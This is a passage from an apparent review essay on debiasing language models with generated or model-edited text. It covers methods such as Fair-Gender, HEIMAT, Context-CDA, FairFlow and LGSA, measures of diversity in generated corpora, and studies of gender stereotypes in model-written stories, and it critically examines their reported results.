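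### How many sentences it takes

Fair-Gender's results stopped improving at about 90,000 sentences. At ten sentences per response, that takes 9,000 responses from GPT-3.5-turbo, or more if the filters remove any sentences. This is far less text than a fifth of Wikipedia, but 180 times the 500 sentences that Han and colleagues settled on.

That is also surprisingly many sentences for this kind of loss, since ADEPT did no better with 10,000 sentences per group than with 100. More sentences may help because they cover more occupations, or because they add training steps if the number of passes stays the same. Repeating a small corpus until the number of steps matched would distinguish between these explanations. If the small corpus did as well, developers could avoid generating most of the sentences.

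### The test that would show whether the filter helps

Fair-Gender reports three kinds of ablation, experiments that remove or weaken one part of a method: removing the loss that preserves the hidden states, replacing the nearest neighbours with random ones, and using fewer neighbours. The first shows how much BERT depends on the preserving loss. The other two show whether the choice of neighbours affects the result. Random neighbours make the selection much more arbitrary, so if the full method does better than the version that uses them, the estimate carries some useful information.

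None of these experiments trains BERT on the whole unfiltered corpus, so nobody knows whether the unaligned sentences, which the filter is meant to guard against, do any harm. The gap in Wang and colleagues' definition can't be calculated because the error with the extra data is missing. The rise in LMS shows that the filtered corpus, together with the preserving loss, did not damage BERT by that measure, but the corpus may have been harmless before filtering.

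The missing test would compare four versions of BERT, trained on all the sentences, the aligned ones, the unaligned ones, and a random sample as large as the aligned set. The random sample would control for the smaller size of the filtered corpus. Repeating the comparison without the preserving loss would also be useful, because that loss might hide the damage. If the unaligned sentences lowered LMS and the aligned ones did not, the filter would have a clear purpose. If all four versions performed alike, developers could skip the filter and keep all the sentences they had paid for.

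No later study seems to have run this test, but *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (2022) makes the basic comparison for swapped sentences. It ranks them by a "gender equity" score, which estimates how much each contributes to the model's fairness. Filtering out examples that reinforce stereotypes made the model fairer than conventional augmentation did. So selection can help, although the paper selected examples for their effect on fairness, not for how well the text suited the model.

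More recent results suggest that the loss may account for most of Fair-Gender's effect. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HEIMAT, a method that uses no external corpus and no filter for alignment. DeepSeek writes short prompts from six templates, such as the beginning of a sentence about a young woman who often appears in a hospital. The target model's completions show which groups it associates with each situation. A program then builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group, and training minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predicted word distributions for the prompts in each set.

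HEIMAT lowered BERT's gender SS from 60.28 to 52.67 on StereoSet and from 58.01 to 50.00 on CrowS-Pairs. Both results are closer to the ideal than Fair-Gender's. BERT's average on nine language-understanding tasks fell only from 79.24 to 79.09, and its CoLA score rose from 56.78 to 57.40. The prompts are also generated text, so unfiltered generated text did no visible harm here. An LMS score would be stronger evidence, though, because the language-understanding scores were measured after further training on each task.

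Lan and colleagues debiased BERT only for gender and race, but its CrowS-Pairs scores for other biases also changed. The religion score fell from 71.39 to 43.81, past the ideal of 50, and the age score rose from 55.23 to 63.22. They do not compare HEIMAT with Fair-Gender. Their table also appears to contain an error. The CrowS-Pairs scores it lists for Han and colleagues' ChatGPT corpus, 51.68 for gender and 57.20 for race, are the ones Han and colleagues report for Wikipedia.

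*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* contains the closest later test of a filter that depends on the target model, though it does not cite Fair-Gender. The filter removes the generated sentences whose meaning the target model is most uncertain about. The researchers compared cuts of 20, 30 and 40 per cent on BERT and GPT-2, and preferred 30. LMS was slightly lower with the 20 per cent cut, which they attribute to noisy sentences left in the corpus. This hints that the sentences a model is most uncertain about do some harm. But the 40 per cent cut did not improve LMS further, and for BERT the 30 per cent cut gave a worse SS on StereoSet. There was no run on the uncut corpus, so the comparison cannot show whether filtering improved the models, or by how much.

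## Rewriting existing sentences with a language model

A language model can edit sentences that people have written instead of writing a debiasing corpus from scratch. The human text supplies the topics and much of the wording, which should keep the corpus closer to the text the target model learned from. The editing model swaps the words that refer to demographic groups, or repairs a sentence after a program has swapped them. Almost all the tests cover gender in English, and the target models are mostly BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

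### Models trained to swap words

Before ChatGPT, developers who wanted an automatic editor had to train one on many pairs of original and correctly gender-swapped sentences. Few such pairs exist, so Tokpo and Calders made their own for the 2023 generator that corrected errors like "Spinster of Science". They started with the output of a word list, including its mistakes. ELECTRA, a model that detects out-of-place words, marked likely errors, and BART, a model that fills gaps in text, replaced them. A classifier then removed sentences whose gender had not changed. Finally, they trained BART to turn the original sentences into the repaired ones, while another network penalized it for leaving the gender unchanged.

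In tests from 2023, repairing the training pairs seemed essential. The full generator changed the gender in 99 per cent of the biographies tested, while a version trained on unrepaired swaps, without the penalty, changed it in only 51 per cent. A BERT classifier trained with that version's output had a gap of 0.162 between the true positive rates for men and women, worse than the gap of 0.105 without any debiasing.

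In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) again trained BART on unrepaired swaps, but this time it changed the gender in 98.7 per cent of biographies. The gap fell from 0.133 without debiasing to 0.051 with this version and 0.044 with one trained on repaired swaps, so repair still helped, but only a little.

FairFlow mainly adds a way to build the word list automatically. The user supplies a single pair, such as "she" and "he", and a classifier finds other gendered words in Wikipedia from their BERT vectors. To find each word's partner, a reversible network rearranges the word's vector so that a few of its numbers hold the gender information, replaces those numbers with the average for the other gender, and reverses the rearrangement. It found pairs such as "baroness" and "baron", and "soprano" and "tenor". With this list the gap was 0.057, about the same as the 0.055 from ordinary swapping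 with a hand-made list. The method could save a lot of work for groups that have no good list, but Tokpo and Calders measured its effect only for gender.

Both generators produced text that was easier to predict than some of the human originals. On a set of online comments, perplexity under GPT-2 was 69.7 for the originals and 64.0 for FairFlow's versions. The comments were full of typing errors, and a generator tends to tidy a sentence as it swaps the words, so low perplexity is poor evidence that an edit is faithful. A generator may also change words that have nothing to do with gender. In one comment, the 2023 generator replaced "Conservatives" with "libertarians".

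### Context-CDA

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (February 2026) presents Context-CDA, a method that uses a larger model to rewrite whole sentences. First, a program swaps the gender words in news commentary. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, then rephrases each swapped sentence to add context. The team drops the 30 per cent of rephrased sentences about which the target model is most uncertain and fine-tunes the target model on the rest.

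Llama-3-8B-Instruct is not very good at the swapping, so it makes sense to leave that to a program. For FairFlow, Tokpo and Calders asked several models for a Muslim counterpart to the sentence "In 1579 he converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism". In ChatGPT's version, the man converts from Orthodoxy to Islam, while in Llama's he converts from Islam to Islam.

The filter uses semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about what a sentence means. Ordinary entropy would treat "The doctor left early" and "The doctor went home early" as two different outcomes. Semantic entropy first groups sentences by meaning. A language model writes several rephrasings of the sentence x, and a program puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other. It then adds up the probabilities within each cluster C_j and computes

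SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) × Σ log p(C_j | x)

where |C| is the number of clusters. If every rephrasing means the same thing, there is one cluster with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. If the rephrasings fall into four equally probable meanings, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. "Anna told Maria that she was late" might score high, because some rephrasings would make Anna late and others Maria.

The probabilities are meant to come from the target model. This is straightforward for GPT-2, but the paper does not explain how the team scored whole sentences with BERT, a masked model.

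The table gives the results on gender.

| Target model and corpus | StereoSet SS | LMS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, before debiasing | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT, plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, before debiasing | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
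| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA avoided most of the damage that plain CDA did to language ability. It lowered LMS by 1.2 points for BERT and 2.2 for GPT-2, compared with 11.5 and 7.9 for plain CDA. It also brought the StereoSet SS slightly closer to 50 than plain CDA did for both models, though plain CDA had already achieved most of the improvement for GPT-2. GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score started so close to 50 that the differences there amount to a few test items. The paper reports that Context-CDA also kept LMS higher than plain CDA did for DistilBERT, T5 and Llama-3.2-1B.

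However, plain CDA did unusually badly here. In the 2022 survey by Meade and colleagues, it lowered BERT's LMS by about one point and GPT-2's by less than one. (The scores before debiasing also differ from those in other papers, especially GPT-2's LMS, which is usually given as 91.01.) The length of training may explain the larger drop. Context-CDA overtook plain CDA on BERT only after about 75 to 85 passes through the corpus, whereas Xie and Lukasiewicz had stopped after two. Dozens of passes through clumsy swapped sentences could do damage that two would not. Context-CDA lowered BERT's score by 1.2 points, about as much as plain CDA did in the survey, so its advantage might be small for a developer who trains for fewer passes.

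The team attributes the benefit to distribution mismatch. They argue that swapping words moves the corpus away from the target model's original training text and that added context moves it back, but they did not measure either distance. A swapped news sentence keeps nearly all of the journalist's words, while a sentence rewritten by Llama contains many words that Llama added. Plain CDA did more harm even though a larger share of its corpus was written by people.

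A likelier cause is that Llama's sentences may be easier for the target model to predict, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments on forgetting. They are also longer, so the swapped words make up a smaller share of what the model learns. Either effect would protect LMS without making the corpus more like Wikipedia or the web. A useful control would be to train on news sentences that Llama has rewritten without swapping any words. Comparing that run with training on the unedited news would show how much LMS depends on the rewriting alone.

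The team's analysis of GPT-2's next-word predictions also suggests that the rewriting affects language ability more than bias. They gave the model the openings of StereoSet sentences and looked at the 20 most probable words from a list of about 200 gendered words. Before debiasing, the most common result was 7 male and 13 female words. After both plain CDA and Context-CDA, it was 8 and 12, although the counts were spread more evenly across sentences with Context-CDA.

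### What the uncertainty filter may discard

Like selection by loss, a filter based on uncertainty may remove corrections to a stereotype along with muddled wording.

In the sentence "The nurse told the surgeon that he would finish the shift", "he" is meant to be the nurse. A model that associates nurses with women might give a high probability both to rephrasings in which the nurse finishes the shift and to those in which the surgeon does. The two readings would form separate clusters and raise the entropy. If "she" replaced "he", the model might give a high probability only to rephrasings in which the nurse finishes the shift. The filter would then be more likely to remove the version with the male nurse, only because it contradicts the stereotype.

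As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 of 1,000 sentences contradict a stereotype, and the filter removes 30 per cent of the corpus but 60 per cent of those 200. Only 80 of the remaining 700 sentences would contradict the stereotype, so their share would fall from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent.

Semantic entropy is probably safer in this respect than the loss-based selection in earlier methods. "He is a nurse" may surprise BERT, but its meaning is clear, so its rephrasings should still fall into one cluster. The risk is greatest in longer sentences where the reader has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and adding context makes sentences longer.

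The published comparison of cuts of different sizes does not settle the matter, because it does not report how many sentences of each kind the filter removed. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may discard valuable complex sentences, and they suspect that the largest cut, of 40 per cent, removed too much variety.

The easiest check would be to label each sentence as stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neither, and compare how many of each the filter drops. A better filter might score both gender versions of a sentence and drop the pair only if the model is uncertain about both. If the model is confident about the "she" version but uncertain about the "he" version, the uncertainty is probably due to gender, and the pair should stay.

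### Natural sentences can keep the stereotype

A rewrite can also sound natural because it has restored the stereotype. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Karri and Mallireddy, 2025) uses GPT-4 to change the gender of a sentence and adjust whatever else sounds wrong. In one example, bridesmaids help a woman zip up her wedding dress. Swapping only the gender produces a sentence in which groomsmen help a man into his wedding dress. In the adjusted version, they help him fasten his tie.

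The version with the tie is more realistic, but it does nothing to weaken the link between clothes and gender, because it still pairs dresses with women and ties with men. The supposedly faulty swap does break that link. In another example, an obstetrician tells "her patient" to avoid heavy lifting. The rewrite changes this to "the pregnant patient", which removes the doctor's gender.

An editor that may change associated words as well as group words can carry the whole stereotype over to the other group. Some of these changes are harmless, such as Karri and Mallireddy's replacement of "She mans the grill" with "She tends the grill", which still has the woman grilling. An instruction to produce a natural sentence does not distinguish between the two cases. Their prompt also forbids stereotypes and new facts, but the tie example shows that a model can easily follow the wording of such a rule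 without achieving its purpose. A program could at least check that the edit kept the associated words.

Their pipeline has other checks. Software confirms that each sentence has the intended gender and has kept its label, screens it for toxicity and removes duplicates, and people read about 5 per cent of the accepted sentences. However, the experiment provides very little evidence about social bias. The sentences come from Winogender, and the classifier has to predict whether each one mentions "cash", which a simple word search would do perfectly. The classifier is also logistic regression on weighted word counts rather than a language model.

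| Training data | Overall accuracy | Male sentences | Female sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 points |
| With plain swaps | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| With GPT-4's rewrites | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 1.9 points |

Plain swapping left the smaller gap, and GPT-4's rewrites gave the higher accuracy, but both differences may be due to a handful of sentences. The paper does not state the size of the test set. The figures in the first row are consistent with as few as 92 test sentences and three mistakes (68 of 69 male sentences correct, and 21 of 23 female ones). In the last row, a single mistake on a male sentence would be enough to produce the whole gap.

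Karri and Mallireddy's description of the experiment also suggests that they split each augmented dataset into training and test sets, although they say elsewhere that they split the data before augmenting it. If they split it afterward, rephrasings of the same sentence could appear in both sets and raise the accuracy.

### Debiasing sentence vectors with edited text

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, wanted to debias the vectors that search engines and other systems use to compare texts. They had GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini turn each sentence of news commentary into a male, a female and a neutral version, and used about 43,000 edited sentences in their test.

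The researchers chose the prompt's few worked examples by looking for the generator's mistakes. A program counts the male and female words in each version and flags any whose count does not match the intended gender. The researchers correct the flagged example the generator was most confident about, add it to the prompt and run the process again, ten times in all. In the final corpora, all three versions passed the check for 82.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's sentences and 83.4 per cent of Gemini's.

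Counting words does not show whether a sentence makes sense. One of the printed examples calls Néstor Kirchner, a male former president of Argentina, somebody's "wife and predecessor". It would pass a word count because it has the right number of female words.

For each sentence, the training compares how far the male vector, m, and the female vector, f, are from the neutral one, n:

L = |s(m, n) − s(f, n)| + β × ‖n − n_old‖

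Here s is a measure of closeness that drops from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart, and n_old is the neutral vector from the original model. The first part is zero when the male and female vectors are equally close to the neutral one. A vector may therefore still encode that a text is about a father, as long as the vector for the corresponding text about a mother is equally close to the neutral one. The second part keeps the neutral vectors where they were, and β sets its weight.

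Deng and colleagues also trained with this loss on sentences made by ordinary word swapping, so their study is one of the few that change the training text but keep the method the same. The table shows the gender scores for the large version of BERT and the base version of RoBERTa.

| Target model and source of the edits | StereoSet SS | LMS | CrowS-Pairs SS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, before debiasing | 59.66 | 86.34 | 55.73 |
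| BERT, word list | 53.53 | 80.34 | 46.95 |
| BERT, GPT-3.5 | 53.60 | 81.47 | 47.71 |
| BERT, Gemini | 54.93 | 82.91 | 48.85 |
| RoBERTa, before debiasing | 66.17 | 89.79 | 60.15 |
| RoBERTa, word list | 60.29 | 88.52 | 50.57 |
| RoBERTa, GPT-3.5 | 59.51 | 87.21 | 48.66 |
| RoBERTa, Gemini | 58.15 | 81.35 | 49.54 |

Deng and colleagues' own figures contradict their conclusion that the word list was consistently worse for fairness. On BERT, the word list brought the StereoSet SS closest to 50, and on RoBERTa, it beat GPT-3.5 on CrowS-Pairs. The effect on language ability was also mixed. Compared with the word list, Gemini's edits left BERT's LMS 2.6 points higher and RoBERTa's 7.2 points lower. All the runs used the same random seed, so the smaller differences could be chance.

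The language models' edits did better than the word list on SEAT and on Bias-IR, which tests whether search results favour one gender. A Bias-IR score of 0.5 means balance, and BERT's average distance from 0.5 was 0.16 before debiasing, 0.29 with the word list, 0.13 with GPT-3.5 and 0.11 with Gemini. The Bias-IR result is the study's best evidence for editing with a language model, and it comes from a realistic use of sentence vectors. But the test is small. Judging by the published proportions, each of its seven categories probably has only about 12 to 23 queries.

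The loss affected the scores much more than the source of the text did. When Deng and colleagues trained BERT on Gemini's sentences and raised β from 0 to 1.5, LMS rose from 64.4 to 84.3 and SS from 51.0 to 57.6. On the same model, replacing the word list with either generator changed LMS by less than three points and SS by less than one and a half. Gemini's corpus also did little to improve older methods. The StereoSet SS stayed at 61.7 with ADEPT and moved away from the ideal with Context-Debias, from 56.7 to 60.7.

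### Human editors compared with models

None of these studies had people do the same editing. The closest comparison is *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023), which is about detecting sexism and hate speech. Its edits had to change a text's label with as few changes as possible, for instance by making a sexist sentence non-sexist. CDA edits instead have to change the group word and keep the rest of the content the same.

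The researchers took human edits from earlier projects and generated new ones with three models: Polyjuice, which is based on GPT-2, Flan-T5 with 0.8 billion parameters, and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data from each source and tested it on several collections of posts it had not trained on. For hate speech, human edits gave the best results and ChatGPT's came second. The difference was statistically significant in all five runs. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best.

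Two of the researchers then read 100 edits from each model for each task. Overall, 57 per cent of the machine edits for sexism and 70 per cent of those for hate speech failed to change the label. ChatGPT did better than the other two models, failing on 14 per cent for sexism and 42 per cent for hate speech. In a typical failure, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a sexist generalization.

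The models also changed too much or too little. On hate speech, people changed an average of 6.7 words or word pieces per text, Polyjuice 1.7, Flan-T5 2.6 and ChatGPT 14.5. ChatGPT's additions could be repetitive. Among its edits meant to make harmless sentences hateful, the five that were easiest for RoBERTa to learn all contained the word "filthy". ChatGPT refused other requests, and the researchers' filter missed some of the refusals, which entered the training data as examples of hate speech.

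The comparison somewhat favored the human edits, because earlier researchers had checked them and removed the invalid ones. Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked to see whether the work could be fully automated, and in 2023 it could not. The result does not show how ChatGPT's edits would have compared after the same checking.

Filtered edits from newer systems look much better. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding misleading shortcuts in text classifiers. For that paper, a reviewer read 100 machine edits that an evaluator model had already accepted. Each edit was meant to remove one feature without changing the label, which is closer to what CDA requires. The label was still correct in 94 edits, and the feature was gone in 98. These figures don't show how many edits the evaluator rejected, and there were no human edits for comparison.

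Language models still make odd mistakes when rewriting sentences about social groups, at least outside English. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) gives an example in which a language model changed the Dutch for "coming out as a woman" to "coming out as young". A word-substitution method made the same mistake.

Human edits may matter less when there is little human-written text. Casula (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, added about 30,000 synthetic examples to 1,000 human-written posts. This improved F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by more than 10 per cent for detecting hate speech about origin, religion and disability. The result does not show whether human editors would have produced better examples.

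A developer can also use edited sentences without training on them. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a version of each incoming text for every group, then average the classifier's predictions across these versions. If the classifier gives a biography a 90 per cent chance of being a surgeon's when it describes a man and 60 per cent when it describes a woman, both versions get 75 per cent. On two text-classification benchmarks and six large language models, this method often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data.

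Because the classifier's parameters do not change, it cannot forget what it has learned, but the quality of the edits still matters. Matton and colleagues prefer to weight each version by its probability under the classifier's own language model. If the editor writes more fluently about men than about women, the male version can take nearly all the weight, so their method tests for this and switches to equal weights when it happens. Every decision also requires several edits and several runs of the model. The averaging works only for classification, so it would not help with a model that generates stereotyped text.

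## Diversity and demographic balance in generated text

Filtering and editing work on one sentence at a time, so they don't ensure balance across a whole corpus. Developers tend to call a corpus balanced when it mentions each group equally often. Equal mention is the easiest kind of balance to get from a generator, but on its own it does little to weaken a stereotype.

### Equal counts, equal contexts and equal variety

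An invented corpus of eight sentences shows the problem.

| About women | About men |
|---|---|
| She is a resilient nurse. | The pilot landed in fog and rang his mother. |
| She is a resilient carer. | His bakery opens at five. |
| She is a resilient teacher. | He sued a dentist over a boat. |
| She is a resilient cleaner. | He designs bridges, mostly in Norway. |

This corpus has four sentences about women and four about men, but it does not pair each occupation and trait equally often with both groups. A model that fitted these sentences would link nursing and resilience to women, so training on them could strengthen a stereotype. The sentences about women are also less varied, differing by a single word, while those about men have almost nothing in common.

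A developer could even out the occupations by asking for two nurses and two pilots of each gender. The sentences about women could still all begin "She is a resilient" and so remain less varied than those about men. Two-sided CDA and Fair-Gender's sentence pairs equalize both occupations and variety across genders, but neither method makes the text varied. For example, the four sentences about women and their gender-swapped copies would form a perfectly balanced corpus with only one kind of sentence.

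### How to measure diversity

The simplest measures of diversity count different words. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023; not the Fair-Gender team) used GPT-3.5 to generate about 9,000 news articles, as many as in a *New York Times* training set. The real articles used 70,800 different words and the generated ones 20,600. Part of that gap may come from length, since longer texts use more different words. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) avoids this problem by averaging the share of different words in a short window that slides through the text.

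Generated text can score higher than human text on moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which measures how varied the words are within a short sliding window. *Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used several models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to write 1.4 million fictional personal records, such as medical notes and emails. The parts compared with human-written collections scored between 0.807 and 0.823, against 0.700 to 0.794 for the human text. However, because MATTR only measures variety within each window, it does not detect whether two records tell the same story.

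Embedding similarity, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of pairs of texts, is better at catching that kind of repetition. The generated health records also did well on this measure, averaging 0.321 against 0.654 for real hospital notes. The comparison slightly favors the generated records, because they ranged from medical care to healthcare administration, while hospital notes are one type of document.

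The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different texts:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities between the n texts, with each entry divided by n. The score is 1 if the texts are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Suppose the four invented sentences about women have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and the four about men have a similarity of 0.3. The sentences about women then score 1.4 and those about men score 3.6, although there are four of each.

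Kim and colleagues used the Vendi score while generating text. They had a model revise each draft to make it more specific and realistic, but repeated revision made the records more alike. Their program therefore accepted a new draft only if a weighted sum of its quality and its effect on the score was high enough. A developer could do the same with a debiasing corpus, calculating the score separately for each group.

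Recent models score low on diversity when the prompt doesn't require variety. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) had two models build ten webpages from each of 100 prompts. They compared the structure of the pages in each set of ten and found an average Vendi score of 2.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 2.4 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which means ten pages were about as varied as two completely different ones. Webpages differ greatly from sentences about nurses, but generating 90,000 sentences from one prompt may also produce little variety.

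### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

The best-known evidence of narrow output comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave language models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers per model to each. They report detailed results for 25 models. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word. If this carries over to debiasing text, a developer who mixes text from several generators may gain less variety than expected.

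The figures look less dramatic beside a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after the correction. People also repeat ideas, such as comparing time to a river, but nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers to the same requests.

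Schaeffer and colleagues still found that many answers shared the same idea. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent included a river. When they reworded the request, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of each model's answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

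Embedding measures of diversity can rise when the wording changes but the ideas mostly don't. The ideas matter more for a debiasing corpus, since a hundred differently worded passages about a kind male nurse still cover only one occupation and one trait. Counting the distinct associated words that occur with each group is cruder than computing a Vendi score, but it is closer to measuring what the target model needs to learn.

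### Variety within each group

Generated texts about one group can be less varied than those about another, even when there are equal numbers of each. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) measures this with precision and recall for each group. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall within the range of real texts about the group, and recall is the share of real texts that fall within the range of the generated ones. If a generator's texts about women were all about resilient nurses, it would have high precision for women, because real texts describe such women too, but low recall, because it leaves out other women.

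Matching group proportions provably guarantees very little. In the simplest example, two groups are of equal size, the model reproduces their proportions exactly, and its overall divergence from the real data is 1. The divergence could be close to 1 for each group, or 0.02 for one and 1.98 for the other.

Vérine and colleagues tested two Llama 3.2 models and two versions of Gemma 3, with one to four billion parameters, on biographies modelled on Wikipedia's. They discarded generated biographies until the share of women matched the real one, about 25 per cent. Precision still differed between men and women by 21 to 25 points, and recall by 6 to 15 points. In most cases precision was higher for women and recall was higher for men, meaning that the generated biographies of women resembled real ones more closely but covered less of their range.

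Stating the person's gender in the prompt and fine-tuning the model on such prompts did not reliably narrow the recall gap. The gap fell from 15.1 to 12.3 points for the larger Llama model but rose from 6.5 to 8.4 for the instruction-tuned Gemma. Concentrating the training on whichever group the model currently handled worse narrowed every gap, but always by less than four points.

Earlier work found a similar flattening in larger models. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared four models with people from the groups the models were imitating, and found that the models' answers varied less on nearly all of its four measures of diversity. In 100 responses to a question with five options, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to choose only three of the options. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes experiments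 in which models wrote more uniformly about subordinate racial groups than about dominant ones.

### Praise that still stereotypes

Flattering text can still reduce a person to a group. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) analyzed 2,700 short self-descriptions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for imaginary people from 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. It identified words that were significantly more common in one group's descriptions than in those of white people and of men. These included "strength" and "resilience" for Black women, "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latina women. White people's descriptions had plainer words, such as "blue" and "fair".

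An automatic filter would flag hardly any of this. GPT-3.5's descriptions averaged 0.93 and GPT-4's 0.83 on VADER, the sentiment tool that Han and colleagues also used, where 1 is the most positive score. Yet the models' descriptions contained more words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white people than descriptions people wrote from the same prompts. The models used only the pleasant words on the lists, such as "tall" and "athletic".

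A better check is to remove the group words from each sentence and train a classifier to guess the group from the remaining text. If it does no better than chance, the groups appear in roughly similar contexts. Cheng and colleagues ran such a test and report 96 per cent accuracy for GPT-4's descriptions and 92 per cent for GPT-3.5's. Those figures may overstate the classifier's performance, since it answered one yes-or-no question per group, and always answering "no" to "Is this a Black woman?" would be right 14 times out of 15. Sentence pairs made by swapping group words pass the test by construction, unless other cues such as names remain.

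Cheng and colleagues also found words that seemed to contradict stereotypes on purpose. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. The researchers suspect that these words came from OpenAI's attempts to reduce bias. They argue that such praise backfires because people usually mention a quality when it is notable, so calling only women independent suggests that independence is unusual in women.

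The same criticism applies to many anti-stereotyped sentences. In Han and colleagues' corpus, one woman is "remarkably" stoic, and the sentence about the Godfather mentions his power only to set it aside. A language model can be affected by the implication without understanding it. If "stoic" occurs only with women, the target model learns to link stoicism to women, which replaces the old association with a new one. StereoSet would score this as an improvement because each of its items concerns a single group and can't show whether the model now treats men and women alike.

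The obvious remedy is to give each trait to both groups, so that the corpus has stoic women and stoic men and doesn't imply that either is an exception. However, like two-sided CDA, this does less to counteract a stereotype the model already has. I expect most developers would accept this tradeoff, though no study has directly compared the two kinds of generated corpus.

Replacing stereotypes with respectful language is not enough. In *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected more than 10,000 completions from a public model. The completions about minority groups stressed diversity and equity so strongly that they overshadowed people's other characteristics. Such a corpus would teach the target model to associate those groups almost exclusively with discussions of diversity.

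### Who appears in generated stories

Older models mostly wrote about men, but many newer ones overrepresent women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the character's gender from the name. Women typically made up between 65 and more than 80 per cent of the characters, and were the majority even among lawyers. At least 80 per cent of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while at least 80 per cent were men in only 5.

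Chen and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they trained the models to be helpful and harmless. They cite GPT-2 XL, which predates this training and made 82 per cent of its main characters men. The explanation is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text. Comparing the same model before and after the helpfulness and harmlessness training would be more convincing.

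The stereotype survived the overcorrection. For every model, the ranking of occupations from most female to most male agreed more closely with people's stereotypes than with US labour statistics. This makes the imbalance harder to repair than it looks. Suppose a generator writes 100 stories about nurses, 96 of them with women, and 100 about engineers, 64 of them with women. That makes 160 women and 40 men. A developer who wants equal counts might keep a random quarter of the stories about women:

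| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, as generated | 96 | 4 | 96% |
| Engineers, as generated | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Nurses, after balancing | 24 | 4 | 86% |
| Engineers, after balancing | 16 | 36 | 31% |

The corpus now has 40 women and 40 men, but most of its engineers are men again. To avoid this, the developer has to balance the genders within each occupation.

Other studies report different gender balances, largely because they measure different things. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gender disparity of about 2 per cent across 25 occupations, but disparities above 10 per cent for ethnicity and for gender and ethnicity combined. Where the genders were unequal, women were again more often in the majority. By contrast, *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological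 Stereotypes* (2025) found more male than female cues, 61 per cent to 39. Its prompts gave the models psychological traits instead of occupations, and it counted cues throughout the story rather than main characters. Developers therefore can't rely on a published gender balance when they use a new prompt.

The imbalance may sometimes come from steps taken before the language model generates any text. In Privasis, 59 per cent of the fictional people are women. Kim and colleagues' program drew a first name from US Social Security data and then set the gender to match. American parents use a wider variety of names for girls than for boys, so if the program gave every name the same chance, it would have picked women more often.

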